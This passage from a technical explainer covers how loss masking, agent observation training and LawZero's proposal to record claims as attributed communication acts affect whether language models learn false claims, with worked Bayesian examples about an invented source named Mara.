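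Masking the block did not prevent any of this. The model learned from how the text after the masked claim related to it, and here that text always agreed with the claim. Chat data in which the assistant agrees with whatever the user says has the same structure, because the user's claims are masked and the model is trained on the assistant's agreement. Such data could make a model more accepting of claims in general, without teaching it any particular one. By the same reasoning, training on replies that check the user's claims and sometimes correct them should have the opposite effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

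### What agents lose when the loss skips tool results

Developers usually mask tool results so that agents don't learn to invent them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, adds that computing the loss on prompts can lead a model to memorise them.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the convention directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 records of an agent working in a computer terminal. About 45% of the tokens were observations, meaning the terminal's output. The two main versions used the same text and differed only in the weight λ on the observations:

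$$L = -\frac{\sum_{\text{actions}} \log p + \lambda \sum_{\text{observations}} \log p}{N_{\text{actions}} + \lambda N_{\text{observations}}}$$

With λ = 0, the loss covers only the agent's reasoning and commands, as is usual. With λ = 1, it also covers the terminal's output. Both settings mask the task description.

Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks. Each version made 16 attempts at each task, and the training favoured the attempts that succeeded. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The single-attempt figure is the average success rate, and the 16-attempt figure is the share of tasks solved at least once.

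| Model and stage | Observations masked: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | Observations trained: 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 18.0% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 9.2% | 24.7% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 12.3% | 23.6% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

After fine-tuning alone, training on the observations had no clear benefit, and the 8B model did slightly worse. The advantage appeared after reinforcement learning, when the smaller model succeeded more often on a single attempt. The larger one became a little less reliable but solved 24 different tasks instead of 21.

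The gap also appeared on 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training. The 4B model succeeded on 13.9% of single attempts when trained on observations and 9.7% when not. For the 8B model, the figures were 14.2% and 12.7%.

Some of these differences are small. The standard errors on Terminal-Bench are about half a point for single attempts and 1.2 to 1.4 points for 16 attempts, so the smaller model's lead over 16 attempts could easily be chance. These errors also don't include variation between training runs. The 4B model's two gains on single attempts are the best supported.

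Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to how the models explore. The version trained on observations kept more entropy during reinforcement learning, meaning it spread its probability over more possible commands, especially their arguments and file paths. Repeated attempts were therefore more likely to include one that worked. Randomness alone was not enough, because when the researchers raised the other version's sampling temperature until its entropy matched, its scores moved by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional task.

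When the mask limited the loss to actions, the model became worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before fine-tuning, even though it had processed hundreds of millions of tokens of that output as context. Early in training, the gradients for actions and observations pointed in similar directions, so learning one helped with the other. The gradients soon became almost perpendicular, and training on actions then did little to improve the model's predictions of observations.

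The toy model likewise got worse at predicting Mara's words when they were masked and the loss included the truth. Training on the unmasked tokens still changes the model's predictions of masked text, because both depend on shared weights.

Teaching the model about the environment first did not help either. A third version trained on observations alone for one pass through the data and then on actions alone for another. After reinforcement learning, its scores on Terminal-Bench were close to those of the version that had never trained on observations. The model may lose what it learned from the observations once the loss excludes them again.

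The loss is an average, so including the observations also cut each action token's weight by nearly half, which complicates the comparison. The benchmarks measure completed tasks, so they only indirectly show whether a model has started to invent tool results.

Terminal output is usually an accurate record of what the computer did. A web page that quotes Mara is also an observation, but including it in the loss would train the model to produce her date. The gain from unmasking terminal output therefore doesn't justify unmasking everything an agent reads.

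### Masking some results and training on others

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more selective mask, used for models that simulate an agent's environment instead of acting in it. They predict what a terminal, search engine or phone would return after an agent's action. These models are meant to invent tool results, which agents can then train against. The Qwen team also found that using this kind of training as a warm-up improved agents on seven benchmarks, which supports the idea that predicting results helps a model act.

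Many tool results contain almost nothing new, such as a reply that repeats the request. The team considered the gradients from these turns noisy, but couldn't delete the turns because later ones depend on them. In the first stage of training, they therefore masked most of these results and kept them in the context. They chose what to mask by comparing the set of words A in the action with the set of words O in the result:

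$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|O \setminus A|}{|O|}$$

Overlap is the share of the action's words that the result repeats, and novelty is the share of the result's words that were not in the action. Together with the relative lengths of the two texts, these decide how much of each kind of result counts toward the loss:

| Kind of result | Example | Share kept in the loss |
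|---|---|---|
| new information | the contents of a file | 100% |
| confirmation of an action | "sent", after an email | 100% |
| short status after a long input | a single status word | 50% |
| boilerplate | an interface repeating the request's settings | 10% |
| echo | a tool that returns its own input | 5% |

The rule needs no human labels and works for any tool, but it measures novelty, and a false statement can be as novel as a true one. Suppose an agent sends the query "lookup bridge opening year" and gets back "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990", which is the wrong year. Only one of the result's seven words, "bridge", was in the query, so its novelty is 86%. The result is also longer than the query, so it falls in the category that always counts in full. It would get the same score if Mara had given the right year.

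## The proposal to record claims and facts in different forms

Masks, labels and corrections all apply to ordinary text, in which a false claim and a fact can have the same wording. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the data before training so that claims and facts have different forms, which they call contextualisation. Many of these researchers work at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal that is developing a system called the Scientist AI.

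The central component of that system, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. A language model instead assigns probabilities to which words come next. Much of the proposal is about preventing an AI system from acquiring hidden goals, but it also contains an argument that a model can learn from false claims without accepting them.

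### Two kinds of record

Every contextualised record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, venue and date. The record is true if the agent said it, even if what the agent said is false. Anything that isn't clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof is recorded as a communication act.

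Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualised record would be that the Society stated this in 2025. The record is true, and the claim inside it becomes a hypothesis, to which the Predictor should assign a very low probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

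Their example of a factual record is "The Earth orbits the Sun". The example is a little awkward, because the statement is neither a single measurement nor a proof, and elsewhere they classify a scientific theory as a communication act when somebody communicates it. LawZero similarly lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Anyone building the system would need a clearer rule for classifying established science.

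Here is the Mara record in the new form, with invented sources and dates:

| Original text | After contextualisation |
|---|---|
| Mara says the bridge opened in 1990. | Communication act: Mara stated in the town's online forum on 3 May 2025, "The bridge opened in 1990." |
| The bridge opened in 1974. | Communication act: The town guidebook stated in 2025, "The bridge opened in 1974." |
| – | Hypotheses in factual form, truth unknown: "The bridge opened in 1990." "The bridge opened in 1974." |

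The original sentence in the second row is treated as a claim, although it looks like a plain fact, because somebody wrote it and a year in a guidebook isn't a direct measurement. Contextualisation therefore doesn't require anyone to know in advance that Mara is wrong. It also covers the sentence about the bridge's tenth anniversary in 2000, which a mask on Mara's words would miss, by turning it into a record of what somebody wrote.

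The Predictor trains on the fact that Mara made her claim, so it should also be able to output the year she gave. Masking the loss on her words can leave a model without that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualised data keep all the information in the original text, and that one could in principle recover a language model's next-word probabilities from the Predictor, but they haven't tested this.

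### Weighing a claim as evidence

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give a statement after taking all the records into account:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here y is the statement in question, x is any condition attached to the query, and $D_n$ is the dataset of n records. $P_0$ is the prior over possible causal models of the world, and it favours simpler ones. The training objective J has to be zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise.

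This is the main difference from ordinary fine-tuning, because an objective that met this requirement would distinguish a model that accepts Mara's date as true from one that only attributes it to her.

But the data never directly reveal whether most claims are true, so the Predictor needs some way to learn about facts it can't observe. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that could account for a record. When the record contains a claim, one of these hypotheses must be that the claim is true. For Mara's record, this gives

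$$P(\text{says 1990}) = P(1990)\,P(\text{says 1990} \mid 1990) + P(\text{not 1990})\,P(\text{says 1990} \mid \text{not 1990})$$

The Predictor has to assign a probability to the bridge having opened in 1990, another to Mara saying so if it did, and a third to her saying so if it didn't. Training on her claim can then adjust all three.

A small calculation shows what the posterior would do. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to have opened in any of the 50 years from 1950 to 1999, so that each year starts at 0.02. Mara gives the right year with probability r, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to give any of the other 49. After she says 1990,

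$$P(1990 \mid \text{Mara says 1990}) = \frac{0.02\,r}{0.02\,r + 0.98\,(1-r)/49} = r$$

Another source, the guidebook, gives 1974. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, its errors are spread evenly, like Mara's, and it doesn't depend on her.

| Mara's accuracy | 1990, after her claim alone | 1990, after both claims | 1974, after both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
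| 2%, no better than chance | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

If Mara is usually right and nobody contradicts her, even an ideal Predictor assigns her false date a probability of 0.80. Contextualisation is meant to keep the Predictor from treating a claim as settled, but it can't supply facts missing from the data. Bengio and colleagues accept this because they define an honest answer as one that reflects the posterior, which can be wrong.

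The Predictor would also have to learn how accurate Mara is. Suppose the data show whether 20 other dates she gave are correct, and only two are. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, her expected accuracy is now (2 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.14. The Predictor then gives her uncorrected claim that the mill closed in 1931 a probability of about 0.14, assuming the same 50-way prior for the mill. Her record on other subjects therefore limits the probability of her claim about the mill, whereas in the toy model of fine-tuning, correcting her about the bridge did not change what the model learned about the mill.

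The probability still rises from 0.02 to 0.14, because someone who is right one time in seven is more accurate than a random guess among 50 years. A model that properly discounts Mara's claims should therefore give her date a little more probability, unless she is wrong so often that her claims carry no information.

### Claims that many sources repeat

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. They argue that ordinary training on these claims would produce models that repeat them. Contextualised records would instead teach the Predictor more about the people making the claims, without necessarily changing its view of the Earth's shape.

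How strongly two people's agreement supports a claim depends on whether one copied the other. Suppose two people, each right 30% of the time, both say that the bridge opened in 1990. If they reached that year independently, its probability rises to 0.90, because two people rarely make the same mistake by chance. If the second simply copied the first, the probability stays at 0.30. The Predictor therefore has to infer who copied whom. Sources and dates would help, and a causal model can represent copying, but web pages often lack reliable sources and dates.

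This also affects how to interpret the experiments with synthetic documents. When 40,000 documents that appear to come from different sources all support one claim, it could be reasonable to accept it. An ideal Predictor might accept it too, unless it gave enough weight to the possibility that one person had fabricated all the documents.

Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, so their analysis doesn't cover attacks that do this. They expect contextualisation to give some protection against poisoned records, because a contextualised record only shows that a source said something. They don't claim that it would stop an attack on the training data as a whole or on the contextualising software.

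### What the argument assumes

No one has published such software yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. If the software files a measurement as a claim, the Predictor is only less certain than it could be, but if it files Mara's claim as a factual observation, the posterior gives 1990 a probability of exactly 1, and no later evidence can lower it. It therefore makes sense to file doubtful records as communication acts by default. Bengio and colleagues still expect occasional errors, and suggest checking for suspicious records and having the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain.

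The mathematics needs several further assumptions:

- At least one of the causal models covered by the prior is correct. The authors consider this plausible because they allow models written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length.
- The data reveal enough about the world as the dataset grows.
- Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a problem this large, and the authors leave measuring the resulting error to future work.
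- A hypothesis in factual form means what its words say.

The Predictor also starts from random weights instead of a pretrained language model, because Fornasiere and colleagues want a starting point without coherent goals. A random start also helps with false claims, since an existing language model has already learned from text that mixes claims and facts. But testing the proposal this way would take much more computation, because the Predictor would have to learn language as well. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model with the new objective on contextualised data, which would take less computation. They think this could provide evidence for their approach, though their safety argument doesn't cover such a model.

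### When almost all the data are claims

The proposal would record most text outside mathematics and the formal sciences as communication acts. The Predictor might then be trained on few statements in factual form about subjects such as local history, so its answers on those subjects could be unreliable.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer gives the Predictor the practice it would otherwise lack. Whenever someone makes a claim about a bridge, the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself, in factual form. Scientific measurements and proofs also train it directly on that form, and it should extend what it learns to other subjects because they are described in the same language.

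But practice alone doesn't ensure that the Predictor uses factual form correctly. It might treat "The bridge opened in 1990" as meaning that most sources give 1990. The paper's answer to this danger is that one fact can explain many different records. If the bridge opened in 1974, that would account for the guidebook, an old newspaper report and a photograph dated 1980. A Predictor that gave the sentence some other meaning would need a more complicated explanation for the same evidence, and the prior penalises that complexity.

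This is more convincing for subjects with varied evidence. If the only records about a bridge are ten web pages that all repeat Mara's mistake, "the bridge opened in 1990" and "most sources give 1990" fit them equally well. The proposal presents its claims about factual form as premises that still need testing. It suggests asking the Predictor about the same claim in both forms and checking whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations of the question.

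Another objection is that sorting text this way means taking sides on whether moral claims, for instance, can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that people who disagree about this can still agree on who said what. They would record "Torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, and do the same with a greeting or a statement of taste, such as "Red is the best color". This makes the records uncontroversial, but Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor will find the right answer to a moral question.

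### Which existing experiments are relevant

Experiments that train models on contextualised text are hard to find. None of the three works on LawZero's research page reports one. One is Fornasiere and colleagues' overview, one discusses the risks of AI agents, and the third tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI.

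The experiments on ordinary fine-tuning can't show whether the proposal would work, because they used token prediction and mostly started from pretrained models. They are better evidence about a simpler version, in which a trainer rewrites the text and then uses the usual loss. Negation neglect suggests that this version may not work. The documents about Qwen3's supposed beliefs are more encouraging, and they more closely resemble communication acts because they attribute each belief to a particular holder. But they also state the truth, so their success may not come from the attribution.

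Krestnikov's experiments are more directly relevant to the argument that the truth is the simplest explanation, because they suggest that a consistent falsehood can be just as simple. To expose such a falsehood, the Scientist AI would rely on other evidence, such as measurements, which Krestnikov's training text didn't include.

There is also some theoretical support for the idea that a network can weigh what it reads by its reliability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed a simplified model and found that training could produce an internal direction separating true from false statements. The model was also more confident in its stored knowledge when the preceding text was truthful. However, when more of the attention mechanism was trainable, the model in one setting soon attended only to the current token and lost access to the preceding text.

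A first test of the proposal could compare three copies of one language model. One would train on ordinary text with the usual loss, another on contextualised text with the usual loss, and the third on contextualised text with the new objective. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the form of the data or from the objective.

### Teaching a model to cite its source

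In the earlier paper *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) also attached sources to training text, but they wanted a model to answer a question and name the training document that supplied the answer.

They generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people, such as where they worked or studied. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then used half of the documents to teach it to give answers with citations, and tested it on the other half.

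Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document gave poor citations on the test half, but repeating it after every sentence worked much better. With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

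Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model associates a single identifier with the whole document instead of with each fact. A warning at the top of a long document might have the same problem, though it serves a different purpose from an identifier. Training also had to include each document with its sentences in several orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

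Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment also assumed that each fact appears in only one document, so it didn't test what a model does when sources disagree.

Source-aware training teaches a model where it learned a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A model trained this way on Mara's claim could answer "1990" and correctly cite her. A user could then check the source, but the model would still have given the wrong year as its own answer. Contextualisation is meant to make the source affect the answer itself.

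Later work has also studied where answers come from. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models on fabricated articles and used a method separate from the model to identify the article behind each answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods were close to chance at telling whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights, and failed when the two overlapped. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that a form of counterfactual training makes models better at identifying which supplied information they used.
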